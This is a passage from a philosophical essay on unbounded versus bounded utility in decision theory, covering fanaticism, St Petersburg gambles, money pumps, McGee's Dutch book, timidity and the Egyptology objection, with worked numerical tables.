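Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who always values two dollars exactly twice as much as one. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected payoff. She also respects dominance, which means she prefers one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. Lin wants to bid for a ticket to the St Petersburg gamble, with the prizes in dollars.

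Like any agent with unbounded utility, Lin prefers such a gamble to every fixed prize, because a version that stops after *n* tosses is worth *n* dollars to her and the full ticket dominates it. But the ticket always pays a finite sum (two dollars half the time), so she prefers it to every prize it could pay out.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that this conflicts with prospect-outcome dominance, their name for the principle that prospect A is better than prospect B if A is better than each possible outcome of B. Lin's ticket is better than each of its own possible outcomes, so the principle implies that the ticket is better than itself, which is impossible.

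Giving the ticket an infinite value doesn't solve the problem. Russell and Isaacs ask what Lin should think of something worth more to her than any amount of money, such as true love. The ticket always pays a finite sum, so keeping true love is sure to turn out better than exchanging it for the ticket. Anything she could have for certain is worse than the ticket if some finite sum is worth at least as much to her, and better than the ticket if it is worth more than every finite sum. So nothing she could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket, whatever kind of numbers we use to measure value. An agent whose utility rises in step with dollars up to 2²⁰ (about a million) and then stops rising avoids this problem and values the ticket at 21 dollars.

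### The same result without expected utility

Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble arises from fanaticism even if Lin doesn't multiply payoffs by probabilities. Their argument also uses a principle they find even more compelling, outcome-outcome dominance, which holds that if A would turn out at least as well as B whatever happened, then A is at least as good as B.

Take any payoff x₀. A fanatic must accept that there is some payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There must also be some x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, some x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. Now consider a gamble that gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on for ever. For an agent who simply counts happy lives and starts from one life, these are the smallest whole numbers that work:

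| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives | 1 | 3 | 13 | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |
| Chance in the gamble | none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Expected lives from this prize alone | none | 1.5 | 3.25 | 13.1 | 105.1 | 1,681.03 |

The whole gamble is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ and otherwise nothing, since it never turns out worse. That chance is better than getting x₂ for certain, so the gamble is better than x₂. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the gamble is better than each of its outcomes. A fanatic therefore has to give up one of the two dominance principles. Switching to another theory of risk doesn't help if the theory is still fanatical, as Buchak's is when utility has no upper bound.

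If an agent's utility is bounded, the sequence of prizes must end. Suppose she uses the exponential function with a scale of ten billion lives, so that one life has a utility of about 10⁻¹⁰. The seventh prize would need a utility of at least 0.027, which is possible, but the eighth would need about 6.9, which is above her upper bound of 1.

### Paying to keep one's own ticket

A fanatic's preferences can also cost her money, even if she accepts these conclusions and says that gambles with infinitely many prizes are odd. A money pump is a series of choices that leads an agent to a sure loss, although each choice looks right to her when she makes it.

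In one example from Russell and Isaacs, Lin already holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers to trade her another St Petersburg ticket, B, plus 100 dollars for A. The ride there costs only 50 dollars, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has just paid 16 dollars. A is worth more to her than any sum of money, including the 116 dollars she would now get, so she goes home. She still has A but has lost the fare. She would have turned back whatever B had paid.

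Lin could have avoided this by predicting that she would change her mind, but that foresight makes her vulnerable to another money pump, which Kosonen uses against fanaticism. In this version, Lin will learn tomorrow what ticket A pays. She can then pay 100 dollars to exchange her prize for ticket B, whose result will still be unknown. Today she can pay 50 dollars to cancel tomorrow's offer.

| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
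|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the offer | ticket A, minus 50 dollars |
| Wait, then swap | ticket B, minus 100 dollars |
| Wait, then keep the prize | ticket A |

The last plan is plainly better than paying to cancel, but Lin knows she won't carry it out. Whether A pays 1,024 dollars or a billion, she will prefer ticket B to that sum, even after the fee. So she expects waiting to leave her with ticket B minus 100 dollars. A and B currently offer the same chances of the same prizes, so she would rather keep A and lose 50 dollars than end up with B and lose 100. She therefore pays 50 dollars to keep a ticket she already owned and could have kept for free.

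Lin's comparison of the tickets relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Kosonen notes that a fanatic who abandons this principle may still pay. Since every option has infinite expected utility, the fanatic's theory permits spending any finite sum to cancel the offer.

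The agent who values the ticket at 21 dollars would never pay 100 dollars for one. If the fee were five dollars, she would swap a prize of two, four or eight dollars for another ticket and keep a prize of 32 or more. The offer can only help her, so she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

One defence of Lin is that she should resolve to keep her prize and then stick to the resolution. Russell and Isaacs reply that she would then be ignoring decision theory in every choice except the one in which she made the plan. Another defence treats Lin today and Lin tomorrow like two players in a game, each of whom acts sensibly although the result is bad. This may be right, but people who break the ordinary axioms in finite cases can use the same excuse. Anyone who defends expected utility theory by pointing out that people who violate it can be led into sure losses therefore can't use that excuse here.

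### Infinitely many possibilities

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's losses to the way her preferences change with new information. The Countable Sure Thing Principle applies to any list of possibilities, finite or infinite, that each have positive probability and together cover every way things could turn out. It holds that if B is at least as good as A given each possibility, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also better given at least one of them, B is better overall. Savage's sure-thing principle is the same except that the list must be finite.

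Lin violates the principle because she prefers B given any particular result for A, and prefers A given any particular result for B. Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for accepting the finite version of the principle apply just as well to the infinite version. One reason, which they take from Frank Arntzenius, concerns advice. Suppose that before Lin sets out for Long Beach, a friend with the same beliefs and values learns what B has paid. He may not tell her the result, but he may advise her, and she knows he will tell her to keep A whatever the result was. Yet by her present preferences she should ignore him and make the swap. Questions with infinitely many possible answers also arise outside exotic casinos. For example, before someone looks out of a window, there is no finite list of exactly how the view might look.

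For gambles described only by their outcomes and probabilities, the corresponding principle is Countable Independence: improving the components of a gamble, even infinitely many of them, improves the gamble. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, derived a contradiction from unbounded utility and a principle of this kind in a 2022 post on LessWrong, *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. Suppose there is an endless sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would give up any of them for a coin toss between the next one and nothing. Let X be the gamble

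1/2 chance of x₁, 1/4 chance of x₂, 1/8 chance of x₃, …

Suppose we now replace each outcome in X with the coin toss that the agent prefers to it. By Countable Independence, the new gamble, Y, is better than X. Y gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of x₂ (half of the 1/2 chance that X gave to x₁), a 1/8 chance of x₃, and so on. So Y is the same as X except that the 1/2 chance of x₁ has become a 1/2 chance of nothing, which means Y is also worse than X. The argument needs only the endless sequence, not utilities or expected values, and no agent with bounded utility has such a sequence.

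Russell and Isaacs show that bounded utility is sufficient for Countable Independence but not necessary. In their example, Maggie prefers the park to staying at home, but she compares options first by their chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. She therefore prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. No real-valued utility function can represent these preferences, because the aquarium would have to be infinitely better than the park. They still satisfy Countable Independence, because no outcome is better than the aquarium.

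*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) gives a general representation for preferences over gambles of this kind. It replaces the single utility number with a sequence of bounded numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. Utility is capped at each level, but one level can matter infinitely more than another. Getting an ordinary bounded utility function from this requires adding Continuity. Russell and Isaacs refuse to add it because they see little in its favour except that it makes the mathematics easier. Without Continuity, a mugger could get anything else Maggie cared about by offering her the faintest chance of the aquarium.

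### McGee's airtight Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, although the person who takes them finds each one favourable. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against agents with unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). It applies to any such agent who thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents the idea as a game in which a man tosses a coin until it lands tails. The table gives the first few bets he offers, in dollars, for someone who values dollars as Lin does.

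| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 (also +93 on toss 5) | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All the bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The series continues in the same way. Each bet is half as likely to win as to lose, but a win pays slightly more than twice what a loss costs, so the expected gain is positive. Whenever the coin lands tails, one bet wins and the next loses a dollar more than the first one won. If the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, bet 1 loses a dollar and every other bet is void. So someone who takes all the bets loses a dollar whatever happens.

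Taking any finite number of the bets does not guarantee a loss. With the first 20, Lin has about one chance in a million of winning 3,145,725 dollars and about the same chance of breaking even, and otherwise she loses a dollar. Together, these 20 bets are worth nearly two dollars to her. Each further bet doubles the jackpot and halves its probability, but the complete series has no jackpot.

An agent whose utility rises with her winnings up to a million dollars and then stays flat would take the first 18 bets and refuse the 19th. That bet would risk 786,430 dollars for a prize of about 1.57 million, which is half as likely as the 786,430 dollars and worth only a million to her.

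Nobody will ever have to decide about infinitely many bets. McGee, as quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, grants that the example has no practical importance, but thinks it would be surprising if rational choice were safe only for people who face finitely many choices. A commenter on that post thought McGee's argument revealed nothing about utility. One can group the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 … so that it appears to add up to either infinity or minus infinity, and mathematicians conclude from this that some series have no sum, not that there is a largest whole number.

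This comparison is accurate. Multiplying each entry in the table by its probability gives row sums of 1.50, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which total 2, and column sums of −0.50, −0.25, −0.125 and so on, which total −1. The totals differ because the gains and losses all stay close to three dollars in size however far the table continues, and the sum of infinitely many such terms depends on the order in which they are added. Lin therefore can't value the whole set of bets by adding up the expected gains of the separate bets. She would do better to look at what the set pays, see that it always loses a dollar, and decline.

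### Is the infinite list to blame?

Arntzenius and colleagues defend unbounded utility by showing that infinite sets of choices can also ruin people whose utility is bounded. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but she suffers no penalty for taking finitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece, but if she takes them all, she loses the Garden. Eve's utility could be bounded, for example if the Garden were worth 10 to her and the whole apple 1.

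Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, she should choose a set with a good result, such as the first million, rather than take every piece merely because each one is worth taking. There is no best set, because she could always add another piece. Lin can treat McGee's bets the same way. If she takes the first 20, no other finite number of bets would give her an expected gain more than a millionth of a dollar higher.

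The case is harder if she faces the choices one after another. She can avoid ruin if she can bind herself in advance to stop after the first million pieces. If she can't, and her choice about one piece has no effect on her later choices, then taking the next piece is always right. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she will be expelled, but they attribute this to her inability to bind herself, which they do not consider irrational.

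This is a good reply to McGee, but it doesn't fully answer Russell and Isaacs, because the pumps they use on Lin involve only one or two decisions. In Eve's case, every way of choosing pieces is worse than some other, so it is hard to blame her for choosing one that could have been better. But Lin passes over a plan that no other plan beats, which is to wait and keep her prize. Arntzenius and colleagues also suggest that some victims of sure losses are rational but lack control over their later selves. That explanation doesn't depend on infinity, so it excuses violations of the finite axioms equally well.

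### What a defender of unbounded utility must give up

Defenders of unbounded utility who reject every principle that covers infinitely many possibilities, and keep the finite versions, still face a contradiction that Russell sets out for people who value happy lives without limit. He credits the underlying result to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and its application to population ethics to Zachary Goodsell.

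Let W be a St Petersburg gamble with a 1/2 chance of creating 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Let X and Y be gambles that each create one life fewer than W at the same odds, so a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than either of them. It seems to follow that W here together with W in a distant galaxy is better than X here together with Y there.

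But someone could run X and Y using W's coin tosses plus one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles.

| | Heads, W = 2 | Heads, W = 4 | Heads, W = 8 | Tails, W = 2 | Tails, W = 4 | Tails, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y there | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
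| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in both places | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The two pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land, so neither is better. The defender must therefore give up stochastic dominance or the principle that the better gamble here stays better whatever happens in a distant galaxy. A bounded agent avoids the contradiction by giving up the second, which she must do even for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

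Goodsell defends decision theory for agents with unbounded utility in *Unbounded Utility* (2023) and the later *Decision Theory Unbound*. Such a theory can consistently keep stochastic dominance and the usual axioms for finite gambles, but it must then reject prospect-outcome dominance and the Countable Sure Thing Principle, and accept that distant events can affect which gambles are better. The proofs therefore show that unbounded utility can't be combined with all of these principles, but they don't refute it outright.

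### Infinity obsession

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic is also committed to what they call infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any certain finite payoff. Suppose a fanatic can have either a finite payoff *x* for certain or a probability *p* of living happily for ever. Her fanaticism implies that, for some finite number of happy years, a probability *p* of living that long is better than *x*. Living happily for ever is better still, so the same probability of it is also better than *x*.

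Infinity obsession is more extreme than fanaticism. A fanatic will refuse a mugger's offer of a given finite prize if the probability of getting it is low enough, but someone with infinity obsession will refuse an infinite prize only if she is certain she won't get it.

With one more principle of dominance, Beckstead and Thomas derive a general version of infinity obsession, on which even the smallest increase in the chance of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite good. They imagine a future civilisation that has become very confident that an infinite payoff is impossible. It must divide its resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If its people are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as success looks less and less likely.

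Beckstead and Thomas think the effect on present decisions might be smaller. A flourishing civilisation in the distant future would be relatively well placed to achieve infinite value if that were possible, so seeking infinite value would favour protecting the future, as the usual reasons already do. But the reasons for acting would be strange. For instance, the main reason not to smoke might be that a non-smoker is more likely to live until someone discovers how to give people infinite value.

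The general version also undermines the case for paying Bostrom's mugger, whose powers are finite. If Pascal thought that keeping his wallet would make an infinite payoff even slightly more likely, a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days could not outweigh that. He would refuse the mugger, but only for the sake of a payoff even less likely than the one the mugger promised. A bounded agent would not give an infinite payoff this priority, because its utility to her is finite.

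### A finite promise

Bostrom's mugger offers one finite prize, and a Pascal who accepts it has none of Lin's problems. The expected value of a gamble with finitely many outcomes lies between the values of its worst and best outcomes, so Pascal never ranks the gamble above all of them. If he considers only such gambles, he can satisfy both the dominance principles and the four axioms.

These arguments are a problem for him if he is a fanatic, because he has to evaluate the St Petersburg gamble. If he gives up fanaticism but keeps expected utility theory, he needs a bounded utility function. As with the axioms, though, any bound will do, including one so high that he still pays the mugger.

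*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* claims that anyone who gives in to the mugging is very exploitable, because anybody can extract free money from them. This is true in the everyday sense, but McGee describes a different kind of exploitation. Pascal loses his wallet in all but one case in 10 quadrillion, and in that case he gets what he was promised. The principles behind McGee's bets and Lin's money pumps rule out avoidable losses that are certain, not ones that are merely almost certain, which bounded agents accept too. The agent who stops at McGee's 18th bet has one chance in 262,144 of winning 786,429 dollars and will almost certainly lose one dollar.

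## Which good bets must a bounded agent turn down?

A bounded agent can refuse the mugger because, below a certain probability, no prize is large enough to change her mind. The bound on her utility can also make her turn down good bets with excellent odds. If she has a 99.5% chance of something very good, she may refuse to trade it for a slightly lower chance of a prize ten times larger.

### The devil's trades

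Beckstead and Thomas begin their paper with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil keeps offering trades, each multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and the person keeps accepting. After 693 trades, the ticket gives about an even chance of 10⁶⁹³ years. After 50,000, it gives less than one chance in 10²¹ of 10^50,000 years, and the person dies that night.

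Someone who maximises the expected number of happy years accepts every trade, because each one multiplies that number by 9.99, but a bounded agent stops early. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each happy year adds 99.99% as much value as the year before, so an endless happy life is worth 10,000 times its first year. The last column below gives each ticket's expected value as a multiple of the first year's value.

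| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 949 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 6,296 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 9,950 |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% | 9,940 |

She makes five trades and refuses the sixth. A life of 100,000 years is already so close to the upper bound on her utility that any longer life could add less than half the value of a first year of life, while the extra risk would lower her expected utility by about ten times the value of that year. She would therefore refuse even if the devil offered 10^50,000 years.

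Raising the ceiling only postpones the refusal, and for a function of this shape, a tenfold increase allows one more trade. If an endless life were worth 10³⁰ times as much as the first year, she would make 31 trades and keep a 97% chance of 10³¹ years. She would make all 50,000 trades only if the ceiling were around 10^49,999 times the value of the first year, and she would then die that night like the person in the story.

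### Timidity, recklessness or intransitivity

Refusing the sixth trade is an example of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. They call a theory timid if, however strictly one defines "slightly", there is a finite payoff *x*, a probability *p* and a slightly lower probability *q* such that a chance *p* of *x* is no worse than a chance *q* of any finite payoff, however large. They prove that every theory is timid, reckless (their word for fanatical) or intransitive.

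If a theory is not timid, then on some definition of "slight", a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. We can therefore start with any payoff *x* for certain and lower the probability in slight steps to, say, one in 10²¹, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the previous one. If betterness is transitive, the final prospect is better than the first, so a one-in-10²¹ chance of some vast payoff is better than *x* for certain. The same steps work for any payoff and any probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

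A series of slight drops can take the probability below, say, 50%, even though ever smaller drops could approach 50% without passing it. On any definition of "close", some range of numbers around 50% counts as close to it. Once the probability is within that range, one slight drop takes it to exactly 50% and another takes it lower.

The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory, but if an agent does maximise expected utility, it is easy to see why a ceiling makes her timid. Let the utility of getting nothing be zero, let *M* be the ceiling, and take any two probabilities *p* and *q* with *p* the larger. Because q/p is less than 1, some payoff *x* has a utility above (q/p) × M. A chance *p* of *x* therefore has an expected utility above q × M, which is more than a chance *q* of any payoff can have.

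Giving up transitivity helps little in the deathbed case. If every ticket is better than the one before, the dying person has a reason to accept each trade when it is offered, whether or not the last ticket is better than the first.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives a similar argument but doesn't rely on it. He grants that refusing some of these trades, for example because utility is bounded, may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism.

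### The raffle and the coin

A defender of timidity could say that a slight drop in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss because the payoff is so large. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a raffle that spreads the loss over many steps. A mechanism saves 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer then offers a series of improvements. Each one multiplies the number of lives the mechanism usually saves by ten, but the improved mechanism fails 1% of the time, and each improvement reduces the number saved in a failure by one.

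| Improvements | No golden ticket (90%) | Mechanism works (9.9%) | Mechanism fails (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 0 | 100,000 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10^1003 | 0 |

Each improvement seems clearly worth making, and if they all are, then by transitivity the last version is better than the first. The last version is a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives. Anyone who thinks that a 0.099 chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 must therefore reject at least one of the improvements.

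With these numbers, the argument is aimed at an agent with a very low bound. On the exponential function, she is timid about 1,000 lives in this way only if her scale is about 217 lives or less. An agent whose scale is ten billion lives much prefers the last version to the first, but she still refuses the tenth improvement. After nine improvements, the mechanism saves a trillion lives when it works and 991 when it fails. The tenth would save nine trillion more when it works and one fewer when it fails. She refuses because her utility from a trillion lives is already so close to the ceiling that she cares more about a 0.1% chance of saving one life than about a 9.9% chance of saving nine trillion. An agent with the hyperbolic function accepts 19 improvements and refuses the twentieth.

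The harm that deters her in the raffle is very unlikely, but Beckstead and Thomas also give a case that involves nothing less likely than a fair coin landing heads.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | one hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | one hour and one second of misery |

If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is extremely close to the ceiling, the remaining 10⁸⁰ years can add less than the second of misery takes away, so the agent chooses A. Beckstead and Thomas see this as an extreme form of risk aversion. A mild headache could replace the second of misery, and Kosonen uses lollipops similarly in her case about enormous harms.

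Whether 10¹⁰ years is close enough depends on the curve. The person who stopped after five of the devil's trades chooses A. If she instead had a hyperbolic function with the same ceiling of 10,000 first years, and a second of misery were as bad as a second of her first happy year is good, the additional years in B would be worth about three and a half days of that first year to her, and she would choose B. But if A offered 10¹⁶ years, the additional years in B would be worth only a third of a second, and she would choose A. With a curve that approaches its ceiling slowly, the example still arises, but A has to offer more years.

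### The same choice at two scales

Wilkinson's own objection concerns consistency. He defends Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, if a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, then a 90% chance of saving two million is better than saving one million for certain.

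Someone who rejects fanaticism must hold that, for some sure payoff and some tiny probability, no prize at that probability is better than the sure payoff. Suppose the sure payoff is saving 1,000 lives and the probability is one in a trillion. Wilkinson asks what this person would say about smaller sure payoffs. She might prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize to saving one life for certain. If we multiply both payoffs by 1,000, she now prefers the sure payoff, so her preference reverses even though the probabilities and the ratio of the payoffs are the same.

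Alternatively, she could say that no prize at one in a trillion is better than even a trivial sure payoff. If we raise the probability in many tiny steps from one in a trillion to 1, then at one of these steps, no amount of value at the lower probability can be better than even the smallest amount at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of trades like the devil's would lead back to fanaticism. Since the steps can be as small as we like, she would have to say that a chance of 10^(10¹⁰) lives is no better than an imperceptibly higher chance of some tiny benefit. Wilkinson finds this sensitivity absurd and thinks both options are worse than fanaticism.

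A bounded expected utility maximiser can reverse her rankings when all the payoffs are scaled up. She avoids the extreme sensitivity, because a tiny drop in the chance of a prize lowers its expected utility only a tiny amount. The exponential agent with a scale of ten billion lives gives up one sure life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people. If we multiply both payoffs by ten billion, she prefers saving ten billion people for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²⁰. The reversal also happens at ordinary odds. If she can save some number of lives for certain or take a 90% chance of saving twice as many, she gambles until the sure number reaches about 22 billion and plays safe above that. With the hyperbolic function, she switches at 40 billion. A function such as √n never produces a reversal, but it is unbounded.

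Wilkinson accepts that scale can matter for money or apples, because a person's first apple may do her much more good than her hundredth. He thinks it can't matter for moral value, since each extra unit is by definition an equal improvement. This is a good objection to a bound on value itself, but a weaker one against someone who agrees that value adds up without limit and caps only the utility she uses to evaluate gambles. She thinks the two choices differ in a relevant way, because one has much higher stakes and so calls for more caution.

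Wilkinson also argues that total utilitarianism, as usually stated, has no natural zero or unit of value, so the same outcomes could have values of 1 and 2 or of 1,000 and 2,000. A rule that depends on scale must then use facts about value that the theory doesn't provide. But someone who counts good lives has an obvious zero, a world with no lives, and an obvious unit, one good life. Wilkinson considers a version of the theory with a fixed scale and objects that it is less simple and that he knows of no independent reason to adopt it, which are much weaker objections than inconsistency.

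### How near the ceiling the refusals begin

How much these refusals matter depends on how large a payoff must be before they start. An agent refuses every larger prize that comes with a given percentage cut in the chance of success only if what she already has is worth a high enough share of the ceiling. For a 0.1% cut, that share is 99.9%. The next table gives the smallest payoff, in lives, at which she refuses every larger prize, with a scale of ten billion and a starting point of zero.

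| Cut in the chance of success | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 billion | 10 billion |
| 10% | 23 billion | 90 billion |
| 0.1% | 69 billion | 10 trillion |
| 0.0001% | 138 billion | 10¹⁶ |

No charity offers donors a sure payoff of this size, so the agent would take almost any favourable bet a donor is likely to be offered. Its refusals matter for choices about the whole future of humanity, in which trillions of lives could be at stake. They also matter for a single life if the value of that life is capped as low as 10,000 first years.

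Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) rejects fanaticism but thinks a bound is the wrong way to avoid it, because it also rules out bets with good odds. In his example, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Funding the research seems better. Barrett objects that a bounded agent may choose the 1,000 lives if the world already contains so much good that saving them brings its value very close to the ceiling, since the research could then add hardly any more value.

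Being close to the ceiling is not enough to produce this result, because the 1,000 lives then add hardly any utility either. The agent prefers them to the research only if they cover more than 90% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. On the exponential function with a scale of ten billion, they cover one ten-millionth of that distance wherever the agent starts, and on the hyperbolic function they never cover more than that, so both agents fund the research. Only an agent with the truncated function would choose the 1,000 lives, and only if she were within about 1,100 lives of her ceiling. Barrett's objection is serious when the sure payoff is comparable to the bound. If the first organisation could save 100 billion lives for certain, the exponential agent would choose it over the research.

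Some defenders of bounds may reply that intuitions about such cases are worthless because nobody can grasp the numbers. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point in defence of recklessness, suggesting that we may be horrified by it because we fail to comprehend payoffs that grow without limit. Wilkinson cites studies of how people respond to small probabilities. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

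This evidence gives a bounded agent little support. It casts doubt on the feeling that paying the mugger is absurd, which is much of the reason for wanting a bound, and it doesn't explain away the appeal of the devil's sixth trade, which has a 99.4% chance of success. Doubts about our intuitions on large numbers support her more, because the belief that a million happy years are far better than 100,000 may be carried over from shorter lives. But when people misjudge large numbers, they usually treat them as more alike than they are, as a bounded function does.

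### What the other ways of refusing cost

Barrett prefers to discount small probabilities, which preserves the ordinary verdict in cases like the research with a 90% chance of success. One version, tail discounting, ignores a prospect's best and worst possible results up to some small probability threshold, except to break ties. In the coin case, a tail discounter who otherwise maximises expected value chooses B, as most people would.

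A tail discounter does much worse at the deathbed. Bradley Monton, whose proposal Barrett discusses, sets the threshold at one in two quadrillion. The discounter accepts every trade until her chance of success falls below that, so she makes about 35,200 trades. This leaves her with roughly a one in two quadrillion chance, and she almost certainly dies that night, although her theory isn't reckless. The bounded agent who stopped after five trades has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 happy years. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it. They add that the discounter cares far too much about tiny differences in probability near the threshold, since she would not prefer 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just under it to one life at a probability just over it.

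Barrett's answer to the chain of trades is that "negligible" is vague, like "heap". Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, he says, a larger payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability as long as both probabilities are clearly not negligible. As the probabilities shrink, this stops being true, but not at any exact point. This vagueness explains why each trade looks good on its own.

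A bounded agent can use part of this answer. If the scale of her utility function is vague, there may be no fact about whether the sixth trade or the seventh is the first she should refuse. But she would still be refusing trades at odds of better than 99%, so the vagueness of "negligible" can't explain her refusals. She has to say that a life of 100,000 years is already nearly as good as a life can be, or that a person who has so much should be extremely cautious.

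### Can anyone refuse every long shot?

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most discussions are too narrow because they only compare a sure thing with a tiny chance of a vast payoff. In practice, people more often choose between an improvement they will get whatever else happens and a tiny increase in the probability of a much better outcome that is already fairly likely. Someone deciding whether to vote is usually in this position, since her candidate may win without her vote.

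Suppose an agent wants to refuse long shots here too, so she always prefers saving one extra life for certain to moving a small enough probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. Tarsney proves that her preferences then form a cycle. The table shows a short version with three equally likely states and the number of lives saved in each.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
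|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one exchange | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two exchanges | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three exchanges | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In each exchange, she gains a life in every state and also loses four lives in one state. The same pattern holds when the chance of loss is far smaller than one in three. With a million states, each exchange gains her a life for certain and carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million and one. By her own rule, each exchange is an improvement, yet she is sure to end up saving one life fewer than at the start. To avoid this, she must allow some long shots, deny that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one, accept cyclic preferences, or claim that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve on it.

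Bounded utility allows some long shots. Suppose that humanity will produce a trillion good lives if it survives and none if it doesn't, that the risk of extinction is 1%, and that the exponential agent has a scale of ten billion. She can either save one life whatever happens or slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Saving a life adds almost no utility if humanity survives, so its value to her comes almost entirely from the 1% chance of extinction. She therefore prefers any reduction in the risk above one in a trillion, the same threshold as for someone who simply counts lives. If the risk were 0.1%, her threshold would be a tenth of the size, while the other person's would stay the same. Bounded utility is reliably cautious only when the choice is between a sure thing and a long shot, as it is in Pascal's mugging.

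Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should favour a middle position that allows gaps in rational preferences. An agent may have no preference between two prospects until she chooses one, and she must then keep her later choices consistent with that choice. In the deathbed case, someone's only firm view about long shots might be that one sure year is better than any chance below one in 1,000 of a longer life. She could stop after any trade, but her earlier choices would prevent her from making more than 6,904. Tarsney admits that his only reason for preferring this position to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive, and he does not answer the arguments for fanaticism.

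## Why would the rest of the world change what a good deed is worth?

If each extra life adds less utility as the total grows, then saving someone counts for less in a universe full of happy people than in an almost empty one. Nearly all of those people lived long ago or live too far away for the agent to affect. An agent with a bounded utility function would have to find out about them before deciding what to do, which seems absurd.

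Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection. He traces it to a 1981 article by Jefferson McMahan, though people often credit it to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It was first raised against average utilitarianism. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be worth 60. If the lives of everyone else who ever lives average 50, the child raises the average and, on this view, makes the world better. If the ancient Egyptians and others lived well enough to bring that average to 70, the child makes the world worse. The couple would need to study ancient Egypt to know whether having the child would be good, although nothing they do can change what happened there.

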